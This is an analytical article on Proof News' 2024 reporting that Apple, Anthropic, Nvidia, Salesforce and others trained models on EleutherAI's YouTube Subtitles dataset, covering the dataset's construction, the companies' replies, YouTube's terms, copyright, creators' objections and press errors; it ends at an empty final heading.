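# Reactions to Annie Gilbertson's Reporting on YouTube Transcripts in AI Training Data

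## What Proof News found in the YouTube Subtitles dataset

In July 2024, Annie Gilbertson and Alex Reisner reported that Apple, Nvidia, Anthropic, Salesforce and other companies had trained AI models on a text collection that included the subtitles of 173,536 YouTube videos. Gilbertson was an investigative reporter at Proof News, which Julia Angwin founded. Wired co-published the article, *Apple, Nvidia, Anthropic Used Thousands of Swiped YouTube Videos to Train AI*, on 16 July. Some of the companies replied briefly and others did not reply. Many creators objected, and YouTubers later sued several AI developers, though not all of the lawsuits relied on this reporting.

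Reisner, a Proof News contributor, had already done similar work on books. In 2023 he reported in The Atlantic that the Books3 dataset contained more than 180,000 books, including work by Margaret Atwood and Zadie Smith. Nieman Lab recounts that he later wrote about film and television dialogue in another dataset, OpenSubtitles. Books3, OpenSubtitles and YouTube Subtitles are all part of a larger collection, the Pile.

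### How EleutherAI made the dataset

Training data is the text, images or video from which an AI model learns. A language model learns by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of text in a very large body of writing. EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, compiled the Pile for this purpose and released it free in 2020. It contains 825 GiB of text from 22 sources, including Wikipedia, biomedical papers, court opinions, computer code and the emails of Enron employees (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, *The Pile*, 2021). YouTube Subtitles is one of the smaller sources, at 3.73 GiB. EleutherAI set it to appear twice in each full pass through the Pile, so it makes up 0.60% of the text used in training.

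Sid Black, a founder of EleutherAI, made YouTube Subtitles with a script. To get search terms for it, the team gave GPT-3, at the time OpenAI's newest language model, a few hand-picked queries and asked for more. They threw out the bad suggestions by hand and repeated the process until the list was long enough. Proof News counted 495 terms in Black's documentation on the code-sharing site GitHub. The terms lean towards educational subjects ("quantum chromodynamics") but also include "cake recipe", "funny vloggers" and "flat earth".

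For each term, the script searched for 1,000 video IDs, the short codes YouTube uses to identify videos, and then removed duplicates, so it could have found at most 495,000 videos. It then requested every subtitle track written by a person, in every available language, and skipped the ones YouTube generates automatically. Gao and colleagues ended up with only 173,651 videos, presumably because some searches returned the same videos and some videos had no human-written subtitles. Where a video had subtitles in several languages, the script split them into one-minute sections and placed the languages one after another within each section, so the dataset also contains a good deal of Japanese, German and Arabic.

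Fetching the subtitles relied on code that Jonas Depoix, a machine learning engineer, had written as a university student. When someone watches a YouTube video in a browser, the web page requests the subtitle text from YouTube's servers. Depoix's code sends the same kind of request without anyone watching the video. On PyPI, a public repository of Python software, Depoix warns that the code uses "an undocumented part of the YouTube API" (an API lets one program request data from another) and could stop working at any time if YouTube changes that part.

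EleutherAI was open about much of this. Gao and colleagues rated every component of the Pile on whether the data was public, whether EleutherAI had obtained and used it in line with the host's terms of service, and whether the authors had consented. YouTube Subtitles met only the first criterion. So did four other components, but those were already in circulation, whereas Gao and colleagues acknowledged that they had created YouTube Subtitles for the project. They argued that including the five did not add significantly to the harm already done, partly because it would be hard to identify particular files in the Pile. A year later, in *Datasheet for the Pile*, Biderman, Bicheno and Gao (2022) completed a standard questionnaire about how the dataset was created. They answered "No" to the question of whether EleutherAI had notified the people whose data it collected.

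Readers of these documents could have learned well before 2024 that EleutherAI had scraped YouTube without asking, but the documents did not identify the videos or their creators.

### How the reporters traced the videos

The reporters looked up each video ID in the dataset through YouTube's public developer tool, which returned the title, channel and category. They probably couldn't have done this with the finished Pile, because EleutherAI had stripped out metadata and shuffled the documents. They presumably used a separate copy of YouTube Subtitles that still had the IDs. That might also explain why Proof News gives the dataset's size as 5.7 GB, while EleutherAI's figure converts to about 4 GB. Their video counts differ by only 115.

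Proof News found 173,536 videos from more than 48,000 channels, with 489 million words between them. That is about 2,800 words per video, counting translations, and fewer than four videos per channel on average. The distribution was very uneven, though:

| Channel | Subscribers (July 2024) | Videos in the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Crash Course | nearly 16 million | 871 |
| Jacksepticeye | nearly 31 million | 377 |
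| PewDiePie | 111 million | 337 |
| MrBeast | 289 million | 2 |

A channel's size evidently had little to do with how much of its material EleutherAI took. This is roughly what one would expect, since the searches Black used to build the dataset favored educational topics, and videos without human-written subtitles were excluded. The dataset includes subtitles from Khan Academy, MIT, Harvard, the BBC, NPR and several late-night comedy shows, and from 146 videos on an African grey parrot's channel. The reporters also found flat-Earth material, thousands of instances of profanity, and some racial and gender slurs.

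More than 12,000 of the videos, about 7%, had disappeared from YouTube by the time the reporters checked. In at least one case the creator had deleted their entire online presence. Deleting a video does not remove copies of its subtitles that other people already hold. The Pile was by then gone from its official download site, but it was still available on file-sharing services. If the developer tool gives no channel name for missing videos, the counts for individual channels are probably also slightly too low.

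Proof News put the results into a search tool so that creators could look up their own channels and videos. The tool sometimes misses entries that are in the dataset, especially when the user misspells a name, so an empty result is only weak evidence that a channel or video is absent. The upload date is a firmer test because EleutherAI collected subtitles for videos up to 1 July 2020. Anything uploaded later cannot be in this dataset, though it could be in someone else's.

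### How the reporters traced the companies

Outsiders generally cannot inspect a company's training data. To find out who had trained on the subtitles, Gilbertson and her colleagues searched companies' white papers and GitHub posts for mentions of YouTube Subtitles or the Pile, she explained in a Marketplace interview, *For data-hungry tech companies, YouTube is a gold mine* (2024). Apple, Nvidia, Salesforce, Bloomberg and Databricks had all described using the Pile. Anthropic and Salesforce confirmed to Proof News that they had used it and denied wrongdoing.

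Most of this evidence is about the Pile, not the subtitles specifically. Applying it to the subtitles requires an inference, which is more reliable for some companies than for others.

Apple is a good case to work through, because it published an unusually detailed account of one model. Mehta, Sekhavat and colleagues (2024), in *OpenELM*, describe a family of small language models that Apple released in April 2024. The argument goes:

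- Apple trained OpenELM on four public collections, one of which the researchers call "deduplicated PILE". It supplied 207 billion of roughly 1.8 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words).
- The Pile includes YouTube Subtitles.
- So the subtitles were in OpenELM's training data, unless someone removed them first.

Apple used a deduplicated version of the Pile, not the exact version EleutherAI released, but deduplication probably did not remove most of the YouTube subtitles. EleutherAI had removed duplicates within only two of the web-page components, for lack of computer memory, so somebody must have done further work. Mehta and colleagues do not describe the procedure. Deduplication deletes repeated text, and the subtitles of 173,000 different videos are mostly not repeats. It might have removed a lecture whose transcript was also on a website, but it would not normally remove a whole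 component.

Apple also skipped texts under 200 characters or 256 tokens. The average document in YouTube Subtitles is about 22 KiB, or roughly 10,000 tokens, so this filter would have dropped few of them.

The paper's wording also suggests that Mehta and colleagues used every component of the Pile. They write that they used "a subset of RedPajama" and "a subset of Dolma", two other collections, and list which parts they took. For the Pile, they give a single figure with no such qualification. The models trained on about 1.5 trillion tokens, less than the full mixture, so they may not have been trained on every document. With this many videos in the pool, though, it is very unlikely that they missed all of them.

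This evidence makes it very likely that Apple trained OpenELM on YouTube subtitles, though the paper does not list them and nobody outside Apple has checked the files. It does not show whether Apple trained its other models on them.

The published papers alone show that Anthropic and Nvidia used parts of the Pile, but not that they used the YouTube subtitles. Biderman and colleagues list models whose developers had used only some parts of the Pile, including one described in a 2021 paper by Anthropic researchers and Megatron-Turing NLG, which Nvidia built with Microsoft. Both models appear under several components, but neither appears under YouTube Subtitles, for which Biderman and colleagues knew of no comparable uses. The list might be incomplete, and each company has trained other models, but it shows that a developer could use the Pile without using the subtitles. Anthropic's spokesperson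 provided some further evidence by confirming that the company had used the Pile in Claude, its AI assistant. The spokesperson noted that the Pile includes a "very small subset of YouTube subtitles" and did not suggest that Anthropic had left that subset out.

### What the method cannot show

Proof News attaches an "Ingredients" box to its investigations that lists the hypothesis, sample, techniques, findings and limitations. The outlet explains in *How We Investigated the YouTube videos Swiped to Train AI* that this format should help readers judge the work. It gives the limitation of this investigation as AI companies seldom disclosing their training data, which prevented the reporters from listing every company that used the dataset.

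This limitation also biases the list, which can include only companies that disclosed what they used. Apple is on it largely because its researchers published OpenELM's training recipe to make the model reproducible. A company that trained on the same text without disclosing it would not appear. The named companies are therefore not necessarily the worst offenders, or even a representative sample.

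The stated hypothesis was that AI companies were using YouTube videos to build models "that may come to compete against YouTube creators". The dataset is relevant to whether companies used the videos, but a list of videos cannot establish whether the models would compete with creators.

The investigation also didn't establish how much the subtitles mattered to any model. Judging by size alone, they would seem to matter very little. Based on EleutherAI's figures, all of YouTube Subtitles comes to about 1.7 billion tokens, or 0.1 percent of Apple's mixture. This is a rough estimate, since Apple split text into tokens differently and the effect of deduplication is unknown. The subtitles could matter more than their size suggests because they are a source of natural speech, which is scarcer in written collections. Jai Vipra, an AI policy researcher, told Proof News that such data was potentially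 a "gold mine" for teaching models how people converse.

An experiment by Gao and colleagues comes closest to measuring how the YouTube subtitles affect a model. They trained identical models on equal amounts of text from the Pile and from two collections of ordinary web pages, then tested how well each model predicted YouTube subtitles it had not seen. The model trained on the Pile did best, scoring 1.43 bits per byte (lower is better), against 1.56 and 2.33 for the models trained on web pages. But it had also trained on film dialogue and on parliamentary debates in many languages, while the web pages were English only, so the gain can't be attributed specifically to the YouTube material. Isolating that material's effect would require training the same model with and without it, and testing both versions on more than subtitles.

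The dataset also cannot establish who broke a rule. EleutherAI collected the subtitles and wrote in its paper that this did not comply with YouTube's terms of service. As far as the evidence shows, the companies trained on copies that EleutherAI had already made public. Whether YouTube's terms apply to a company that did this depends on the contract's wording and on who agreed to it.

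## What the companies said, and what YouTube's terms forbid

Anthropic was the only company to address YouTube's terms when Proof News asked for comment. Spokesperson Jennifer Martinez said that "YouTube's terms cover direct use of its platform" and that using the Pile was a different matter. On possible violations, she said, "we'd have to refer you to The Pile authors." The other companies defended themselves on different grounds or did not comment.

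### The replies to Proof News

Martinez acknowledged that Anthropic had used the Pile for Claude, and Anthropic confirmed it again to Vox in August 2024, according to The Verge. Martinez did not specify which versions of Claude or whether Anthropic was still using the Pile. Her description of the subtitles as a "very small subset" is fair, but their size has little to do with whether Anthropic needed permission.

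Her referral is odd, because Gao and colleagues had already written in their paper on the Pile that they had not collected the subtitles in line with YouTube's terms. Anyone at Anthropic who read the paper before training on the Pile would have known this. EleutherAI did not reply to Proof News, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Apple, and others allegedly trained AI using 173,000 YouTube videos* adds that the group had not answered any other publication either.

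Salesforce's vice president of AI research, Caiming Xiong, confirmed that the company had used the Pile to build a model for "academic and research purposes" and stressed that the dataset was "publicly available". A spokesperson told Quartz that the work dated from 2021 and that the Pile came with a "permissive license".

Xiong may well be right that Salesforce built the model for research, but the model did not stay inside a research project. Salesforce released it to the public in 2022, and by July 2024 people had downloaded it at least 86,000 times from Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Many of them were presumably researchers too, so the release doesn't show that Xiong's account was false.

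The other two points are weaker. Public availability does not imply permission, and Gao and colleagues had rated the two separately. As for the license, EleutherAI could not license text it did not own. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Common Pile v0.1*, a paper about EleutherAI's later dataset, that compilers often release a large text collection under an open license, but this does not change who owns the copyright in each document.

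Nvidia declined to comment, and Apple, Databricks and Bloomberg did not respond. Readers should not infer much from this, since Bloomberg, for example, had an obvious reason to keep quiet: authors were already suing it over its training data. The companies' own papers remain the best evidence of what they did.

### Apple's statement about OpenELM

Apple responded two days later, on 18 July, but to other outlets. It told 9to5Mac, an Apple news site, that OpenELM does not power any of its AI or machine learning features, including Apple Intelligence, the AI features it had recently announced for its devices. Apple said it had made OpenELM only for research and had no plans for new versions.

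Proof News reported that Apple had trained OpenELM on the Pile, and none of this contradicts that. It did not report that OpenELM ran on iPhones. It did mention that Apple released the model weeks before announcing new AI features for iPhones and MacBooks, and a reader could easily have connected the two. Apple rejected that connection but did not dispute that it had trained the model on the Pile.

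Some outlets reported this correctly. The Mashable article *Apple breaks silence on claims it used 'swiped YouTube videos'* (2024) concluded that Apple "doesn't deny" using the dataset for OpenELM. Neely went further in *Apple Intelligence wasn't trained on stolen YouTube videos*, writing that Apple had acknowledged using it.

Other outlets turned the statement into a denial. The line under the headline of iMore's *Apple Intelligence wasn't trained using data taken without permission, company claims* reads, "No, Apple hasn't used YouTube to train its AI models." This is almost certainly wrong if "YouTube" includes subtitles in someone else's dataset, given what Mehta and colleagues wrote about OpenELM's training data. Cult of Mac's *Apple denies using YouTube videos for training Apple Intelligence* has a more careful headline, but in its first sentence Apple rejects reports about "Apple Intelligence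 and its AI model". A single sentence in iDrop News' *Apple Accused of Training AI From Stolen YouTube Videos* reports that Apple denies the allegation and states that it used the videos for an experimental research model.

The 9to5Mac article also makes a subtler mistake. It concludes that the YouTube subtitles aren't part of Apple Intelligence because OpenELM isn't, but a company can train two models on the same data. The article also quotes better evidence. Apple had earlier described the training data for Apple Intelligence as licensed data plus public data "collected by our web-crawler", and the Pile is neither. If that description is complete, Apple Intelligence was not trained on the Pile, which seems likely. Neely attributes the stronger claim, that the Pile wasn't used for Apple Intelligence, directly to Apple but doesn't quote the company.

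### What the terms prohibit

YouTube's *Terms of Service* (2023), dated 15 December 2023, applied when Proof News published and were still current in early 2026. They list ten restrictions, of which three matter most here:

- Users may not download, reproduce or otherwise use any content unless the service expressly allows it, or unless YouTube and (where applicable) the rights holder have agreed in writing.
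- Users may not access YouTube by "automated means (such as robots, botnets or scrapers)". There are exceptions for public search engines and for anyone with YouTube's prior written permission.
- Users may view or listen to content only for "personal, non-commercial use".

In YouTube's terms, "Content" includes text such as comments and scripts, so it presumably includes subtitles. An archived copy of the terms from April 2021, a few months after EleutherAI released the Pile, has the same restrictions on downloading and automated access.

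EleutherAI's script clearly falls under the ban on automated access. Jonas Depoix, who wrote the code for fetching subtitles, said on GitHub that YouTube could have blocked it in many ways but had not. Under the terms, however, YouTube does not give up its rights by failing to act immediately, so leaving the code unblocked did not give anyone permission to use it.

YouTube may have waited too long to sue. Under its terms, either side has one year to sue after a claim arises. EleutherAI collected the subtitles in 2020. If the terms had the same limit then, any contract claim over the collection had probably expired well before July 2024, unless a court decided the year began only when YouTube found out.

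Many articles about the investigation quoted YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, on a "clear violation" of the terms. He had said this to Bloomberg three months earlier, not in response to Proof News. Confino (2024) reports in *OpenAI could be in a 'clear violation' of YouTube's terms of service* that Mohan was discussing Sora, OpenAI's video generator. He did not know whether OpenAI had used YouTube videos for Sora, but said that doing so would be a clear violation and that the rule covered transcripts as well as videos. His remark therefore applies to the kind of material in YouTube Subtitles. It is less clear that it applies to a company that gets a transcript from someone else, which Bloomberg had not asked about.

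Jack Malon, a spokesperson for Google, which owns YouTube, told Proof News that the company had worked for years to stop "abusive, unauthorized scraping". He did not answer when the reporters asked about other companies training on the material.

Google also trains its own models on YouTube videos. The New York Times reported earlier in 2024 that Google used text from the videos, and a Google spokesperson told the newspaper that its agreements with creators permitted this. The terms give that position considerable support. Creators keep ownership of their videos but grant YouTube a free worldwide license to use them in connection with the service and with "YouTube's (and its successors' and Affiliates') business". The terms define "YouTube" as Google LLC, so the license is very broad. It doesn't mention AI training, though, and a creator could still argue that nobody uploading a video would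 have understood the license to cover it.

The terms, then, mainly protect YouTube's control over who may take material from the platform. Igor Jablokov, the head of an AI startup, told Fortune that the company is strict because "Google wants that data for its own models."

### Whether the terms reach companies that used the Pile

Anthropic argues that it did not breach YouTube's terms, because the terms bind people who use YouTube and Anthropic used a dataset instead.

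The wording of YouTube's terms mostly supports the premise that they bind only people who agreed to them. The list of restrictions starts with "The following restrictions apply to your use of the Service", and people who do not accept the agreement may not use YouTube. More generally, a contract binds those who agreed to it, so someone who has never visited YouTube and receives a subtitle file from a friend has not broken an agreement with YouTube.

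Anthropic is probably not in that position, however. Companies like these generally use YouTube, if only to post their own videos, and under the terms, anyone who uses it for a company accepts the agreement on the company's behalf. The harder question is whether the agreement limits what YouTube users may do with content they got elsewhere.

YouTube's restrictions seem to apply only to use of the service, because the opening line limits the whole list to that. Read in isolation, the first restriction could be read to include subtitles in the Pile, since it covers use of "any part of the Service or any Content". But that broad reading would have strange results. For example, a company with a YouTube channel might need YouTube's written permission to copy a transcript that a creator had posted on their own website.

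Another sentence in the terms looks more helpful to creators. Under it, the limited license that other users get to watch an uploaded video includes no right "to make use of your Content independent of the Service". But this only withholds permission, and copyright law determines whether a company needs permission.

Anthropic's other premise is that it used a dataset and not the platform. As far as anyone has shown, that is true of the Pile. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic, Nvidia, Apple and Salesforce used YouTube transcripts to train AI* (2024) pointed out on the day of publication that nobody had accused the four companies of scraping this material themselves. But YouTubers later alleged in lawsuits that Nvidia and other developers had taken videos directly from YouTube, and Anthropic's argument would not apply to a company that had done so.

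So the argument that training on the Pile did not breach a contract with YouTube is probably correct. But the contract gives YouTube little protection once one group has scraped and published the subtitles, because everyone else can then use them without breaking YouTube's terms, even if they know how the group obtained them. Creators have even less protection, because nothing in the terms expressly lets one user enforce the restrictions against another.

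### Why copyright is a separate question

Copyright protects original work once someone has recorded it, and it binds people whether or not they have agreed to YouTube's terms. A company that downloads the Pile copies every subtitle file in it. Whether this is lawful depends on whether copyright protects the text, whether the owner licensed the copying, and whether an exception applies. In the United States, the main possible exception is fair use, which allows some copying without permission. Martinez's reply to Proof News does not address any of these copyright questions.

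SiliconANGLE doubted that creators had much of a copyright claim, since the US Supreme Court has held that nobody can own facts. This objection is weak because even if a chemistry lecture consists entirely of facts, the lecturer chose the words that the subtitles reproduce.

Gao and colleagues argued that the Pile was fair use. They said that non-commercial use is "preemptively fair use", that they were using the texts for a new purpose, and that language models need whole documents to learn long-range connections. The first claim is too strong, because US courts weigh non-commercial use alongside other factors. A company selling an AI assistant could not rely on that claim anyway and would have to rely on the new purpose. Gao and colleagues did not argue that a new purpose would be enough for a commercial product.

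In August 2024 three authors sued Anthropic for copyright infringement, alleging that it had trained Claude on pirated books in another part of the Pile, as Publishers Weekly reported. The defence that Anthropic had not used YouTube directly would not have answered that claim, because copyright is a separate question from YouTube's terms. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case, and a judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026, according to *Copyright Claimholders' Class Action Against Anthropic* by Lieff Cabraser, a law firm that represented the authors. The firm's *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025) explains that the settlement pays for books Anthropic downloaded from two pirate libraries, LibGen and PiLiMi. It does not pay YouTube creators for their subtitles or decide their copyright claims.

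### YouTube's setting for outside AI companies

In December 2024, YouTube began letting creators allow other companies to train AI on their videos. The setting is off by default. Creators can allow all outside companies or choose from a list, which at launch had 17 companies, including Anthropic, Apple, Nvidia and OpenAI but not Salesforce (The Decoder's *YouTube's new controls let creators decide if AI can train*). Creators have no similar setting for Google's own training, as Peters (2024) noted at the time in *YouTube is letting creators opt in to allowing third-party AI training*.

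At first the setting mostly recorded a creator's preference. YouTube was still exploring "options for authorized methods to access content", according to the announcement quoted in Slashdot's *YouTube Is Letting Creators Opt Into Third-Party AI Training* (2024), and unauthorized scraping remained prohibited. According to YouTube's current help page, *Your content & third-party training*, YouTube may now share a video with a company if the creator and all other rights holders have allowed it. YouTube does not arrange payment and warns that it can't control what the company does with the video.

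The help page does not connect the setting with the Proof News findings, and the setting does little for the creators in the dataset. Companies look up permissions by video ID, but EleutherAI removed the IDs when it assembled the Pile, so a company that still has the Pile can't easily check whose subtitles it has, even if it wants to respect the setting.

### EleutherAI's next dataset

In June 2025 EleutherAI and a group of universities and companies released the Common Pile, eight terabytes of openly licensed or public domain text. EleutherAI calls it the successor to the Pile. The project was under way before the criticism of July 2024, so it did not start as a response to it. EleutherAI's announcement, *The Common Pile v0.1*, describes two years of work, and the group had already previewed the project at a meeting with Mozilla in June 2024, a month before the investigation.

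The announcement does not mention Proof News or the old subtitles. In it, EleutherAI argues that copyright lawsuits in general have barely changed where companies get their data but have made companies much less willing to describe it. Researchers at some companies had told EleutherAI that they could not publish because of lawsuits. If EleutherAI is right, an investigation like Gilbertson and Reisner's will be harder to repeat, because theirs relied on companies describing their training data in public.

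The Common Pile also includes YouTube transcripts, but Kandpal and colleagues used only videos under CC BY, a Creative Commons license that lets anyone reuse a work if they credit its creator. YouTube lets people choose this license when they upload. The researchers did not rely on the label alone, because people often upload other people's work and mark it as free to use. They picked more than 2,000 channels by hand and rejected an existing dataset, YouTube Commons, because they were not confident that its license information came from the copyright holders. They transcribed the videos with Whisper, a speech recognition model, instead of fetching subtitles.

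| | YouTube Subtitles (2020) | YouTube part of the Common Pile (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Videos | 173,536 | 998,104 after filtering |
| Amount of text | about 4 GB | 18.6 GB |
| How the makers found videos | 495 search terms | over 2,000 hand-picked channels |
| Creators' permission | none | CC BY license |
| Source of the text | subtitles written by people | speech recognition |

The figures for the filtered version come from the dataset's page, Common Pile's *Creative Commons YouTube*. EleutherAI and its partners found over four times as much YouTube text under an open license as EleutherAI had earlier taken without one. The Common Pile also seems an adequate substitute for the Pile. In EleutherAI's small-scale comparison, models trained on either collection performed about equally well, though both did worse than models trained on FineWeb, a much larger collection of unlicensed web text.

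The Common Pile does not obviously solve the problem with YouTube's terms, however. A CC BY license settles most of the copyright question, but YouTube's ban on automated access makes no exception for openly licensed videos. Kandpal and colleagues retrieved more than 1.1 million videos, with over 470,000 hours of content, presumably by automated means. Their account of the collection does not mention permission from YouTube, so they may have had permission only from the creators.

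The Common Pile gives creators somewhat more recourse than the Pile did. In 2022, Biderman and colleagues answered "No" when asked whether people who had consented to the use of their data in the Pile could later withdraw that consent. The Common Pile's page invites anyone who finds a wrongly licensed video to report it. This helps creators whose work someone else has mislabeled, but it is less useful to those who chose CC BY years ago without thinking of AI. Kandpal and colleagues acknowledge that an open license does not necessarily mean the work's owner had AI training in mind.

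## What creators objected to, and how the press retold the findings

None of the creators who spoke to Proof News had known that EleutherAI took their subtitles. Most objected once they found out, but not all for the same reason, and a remedy that satisfied one might not address another's objection.

### The objections

Julie Walsh Smith, who runs Complexly, said she was frustrated that AI companies had used its educational videos "without our consent". Complexly produces Crash Course and SciShow, which together had more than 1,000 videos in the dataset. Dave Wiskus, the chief executive of Nebula, a streaming service partly owned by its creators, called such use "theft" and said that using people's work without asking was disrespectful. His complaint doesn't depend on the word "theft", which is a loose description because the creators still have their subtitles and the legal question is about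 copying.

David Pakman, who hosts a politics show on YouTube, argued that if AI companies make money from his work, he should get some of it. Nearly 160 of his videos are in the dataset, and four people work full time on his show. He pointed out that some media companies had recently signed paid deals. Those deals show that AI companies will pay for some material, but a payment in proportion to size would probably be tiny for Pakman, because his videos make up about a thousandth of YouTube Subtitles, itself a very small part of the Pile.

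Dave Farina, who teaches chemistry and other sciences on "Professor Dave Explains", was worried about being replaced. He said that if a company profits from his work by building something that puts him out of a job, there should be a conversation about compensation or regulation. Creators disagreed about whether that would happen. Several told Gilbertson that audiences won't connect with machine-made material as they do with a person's work, according to *Hijacking YouTube*, an article in Passionfruit, a publication for online creators.

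Two examples in the Proof News article don't illustrate the dataset's risks very well. Pakman had found a TikTok video in which a clone of conservative commentator Tucker Carlson's voice read Pakman's script word for word. That is a real harm, but whoever made the video needed only the script and a voice-cloning tool, and could have made it even if EleutherAI had never collected any subtitles. Marcia, who looks after the African grey parrot in the dataset, feared that someone would make a digital duplicate of the bird. YouTube Subtitles has no sound or pictures, so a model couldn't learn the parrot's voice from it.

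Abigail Thorn, an actor who makes the philosophy channel Philosophy Tube, wrote on social media that she lay on the floor and cried when she heard the news, and that it made her want to give up writing. In a recording that Marketplace broadcast, she said the companies were selling something she had put "a little bit of my heart and soul into". Gilbertson told the program that a number of other YouTubers also felt violated, small and unimportant. Payment alone probably wouldn't settle this objection, though asking creators first might have prevented some of it.

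The technology reviewer Marques Brownlee, with 19 million subscribers, had the largest audience of the creators who responded publicly, though only seven of his videos are in the dataset. He was less critical of Apple than most. In a post reproduced in Engadget's *Apple, NVIDIA and Anthropic reportedly used YouTube transcripts without permission* (2024), he wrote that Apple got its data from other companies, one of which had scraped transcripts, and that Apple "technically avoids 'fault' here" because it did not do the scraping. This is close to Anthropic's defence, although Brownlee's quotation marks around "fault" suggest that he didn't think it settled the matter.

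Brownlee also objected because he pays a service by the minute for accurate transcriptions, which he uploads to YouTube. Benzinga quoted him as saying that companies that scrape transcripts are "stealing paid work in more than one way". EleutherAI's method strengthens his objection, because its script kept only subtitles written by people and so selected videos on which somebody had spent money or time to get the words right.

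### What the testimony can show

Proof News tried to contact the owners of the channels it named, but many did not reply. Those channels were mostly large or well known, and owners with a grievance were presumably more likely to answer. A handful of interviews therefore cannot show how many of the 48,000 channels' owners objected, or which objection was most common. The interviews are better evidence that nobody asked for permission, especially since EleutherAI had already acknowledged in its datasheet that it notified no one.

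Gilbertson also described milder reactions in her interviews. One YouTuber, who writes a history show, wasn't surprised by the news and attributed it to capitalism. Some creators already used AI tools for research or organization. Others weren't opposed to sharing their data but thought companies should have told them, given them a choice and perhaps paid them. Passionfruit went further and supposed that many if not most creators would have agreed to a formal request, but its article offers no evidence for this.

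Some creators have since chosen to license their footage for AI training, Semafor reported in October 2025. One of them, Kameron Buckner, who posts legal tips, had signed up with a company called Troveo. She hoped her videos would improve Black representation in AI, though she hadn't yet earned anything from them. Her participation is consistent with the objections of 2024 because she chose it herself.

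### How much of the report was new

Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about language models, commented a couple of days after publication that the story was "nothing new". The Pile was four years old, and developers had used it widely since before most people had heard of language models. He did find the response notable, because he thought hardly anyone in 2020 would have cared that academic researchers were sharing YouTube subtitles.

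Willison also corrected Thorn, who had written that EleutherAI's "stolen data was sold to Apple, Nvidia, and other companies". EleutherAI had been giving the Pile away since 2020. Willison called Thorn's wording a slight misrepresentation, which seems fair, but the error matters to anyone who wants payment. Creators had no sale proceeds to share, so any money would have to come from the companies that built products with the data.

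Willison was right about the dataset, but the report added to what people knew about it. Gilbertson told Marketplace that she and her colleagues already knew developers had trained AI on YouTube Subtitles, but "nobody had cracked it open" and reported what was inside. EleutherAI's documents had not named any creators. Creators could hardly object before they knew they were included, so the names and Reisner's search tool probably account for much of the reaction Willison noticed.

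The companies' confirmations added less new information. Salesforce had already described its use of the Pile in a paper, but Anthropic's statement linked the Pile to Claude, a commercial product.

Even the facts that were already public were hard to find, and few YouTubers would have tracked them down on their own. Gilbertson told Passionfruit that it took weeks to work out who had used the subtitles.

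### Gilbertson's own views

Gilbertson was more openly critical in interviews than in the article. She told Passionfruit that nothing requires AI companies to disclose their training data, and that until someone clarifies the rules, she expects big technology companies to write their own. On Marketplace she argued that people had got used to companies tracking them to sell them things, but that training on their work and personal posts was "totally different terms". She thought news publishers could not really stay neutral, because AI companies were probably taking their work whether or not they signed a deal. Just before the interview, she had looked up Marketplace and found one of its videos in the dataset.

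Gilbertson did not exaggerate the scale, telling Passionfruit that the Pile is a small fraction of what companies train on. Her argument was weaker when she linked the findings to video generators, asking on Marketplace what they could produce in five or ten years. Her worry about competition was reasonable, but a plain-text dataset provides little evidence for it.

### How details shifted in the retelling

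Much of the early coverage was accurate. Engadget reported that the dataset contains no videos or images, and later added statements from Google and Apple. Opinions about the findings varied. SiliconANGLE said the dispute seemed to be a "storm in a teacup", while Hypertext (2024), a South African technology site, wanted AI development to pause until the theft problem was solved. Tubefilter's *Creators need stronger protections to combat an "evolving problem"* called for a US law on training datasets like the one the European Union had recently passed.

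Apple told TechRadar that websites could opt out of its AI training. The Pixel Envy blog post *YouTube Subtitles Included in Large Data Set* pointed out that this didn't help YouTubers, because a site opts out through robots.txt, a file that lists what automated visitors should leave alone. Individual channels can't set their own robots.txt, so only YouTube could have opted out.

The most common slip was to write "videos" instead of "subtitles", and it began with Proof News. Its headline referred to companies using "Thousands of Swiped YouTube Videos", and its key findings described the training data as 173,536 YouTube videos. The article explains that the dataset is plain text, but other outlets sometimes repeated the number without that explanation. Molla correctly referred to subtitles in the headline and text of *AI companies are sucking in YouTube subtitles for training*, but displayed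 the figure in large type as "YouTube videos used for AI training". Someone who saw only that would reasonably think the companies had trained on footage.

Other outlets wrongly reported that the companies that used the dataset had done the scraping. Denzer's *Apple, NVIDIA, Salesforce & more accused of scraping YouTube videos* attributes the scraping to unnamed "data collectors" in the text but accuses the companies in the headline. TweakTown's headline, *Apple and NVIDIA busted swiping YouTube videos to train AI models*, makes the same accusation. A podcast description, *A new investigation finds big tech companies scraped scores of YouTube video*, says Apple and Nvidia scraped subtitles from "hundreds of thousands" of videos, which also inflates the count. Misattributing the scraping is a worse mistake than writing "videos" instead of "subtitles", because Anthropic's argument about YouTube's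 terms depends on its not having collected the subtitles itself.

Gizmochina (2024) reported on 17 July that Apple had apparently used the videos to train Apple Intelligence, whereas Proof News had named the OpenELM model. These errors all made the companies' conduct look more direct or more commercial than the evidence showed, while the later errors about Apple's statement mostly had the opposite effect.

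The most serious mix-up came almost two years later, in coverage of a lawsuit that three YouTube channels, including h3h3Productions, filed against Apple in April 2026 over its training data. In *Apple Faces Lawsuit From Three YouTubers Over AI Video Scraping*, written for Gadget Review, Barrientos reported that the suit accused Apple of scraping 173,536 videos from 48,000 channels, and credited Proof News with exposing the practice. Other reports name a different dataset, Panda-70M. According to AppleInsider, the plaintiffs cite a paper in which Apple's researchers disclosed that they had trained on this video dataset. The OECD's *Apple Sued for Scraping YouTube Videos to Train AI Models* (2026), an entry in an international database of AI incidents, also names Panda-70M.

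Barrientos seems to have merged two stories about Apple and YouTube, in a way that misleads readers about both. Apple could train on the YouTube Subtitles dataset without accessing YouTube, while the plaintiffs allege that Apple bypassed YouTube's protections to download footage. Barrientos also wrote that Apple had denied using the Pile, but Apple's 2024 statement did not deny it.

Android Authority's headline *Apple sued for allegedly scraping 70 million YouTube videos* (2026) refers to videos, but the article describes Panda-70M as an index of clips, and one video can supply many clips.

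### Later citations and Reisner's larger datasets

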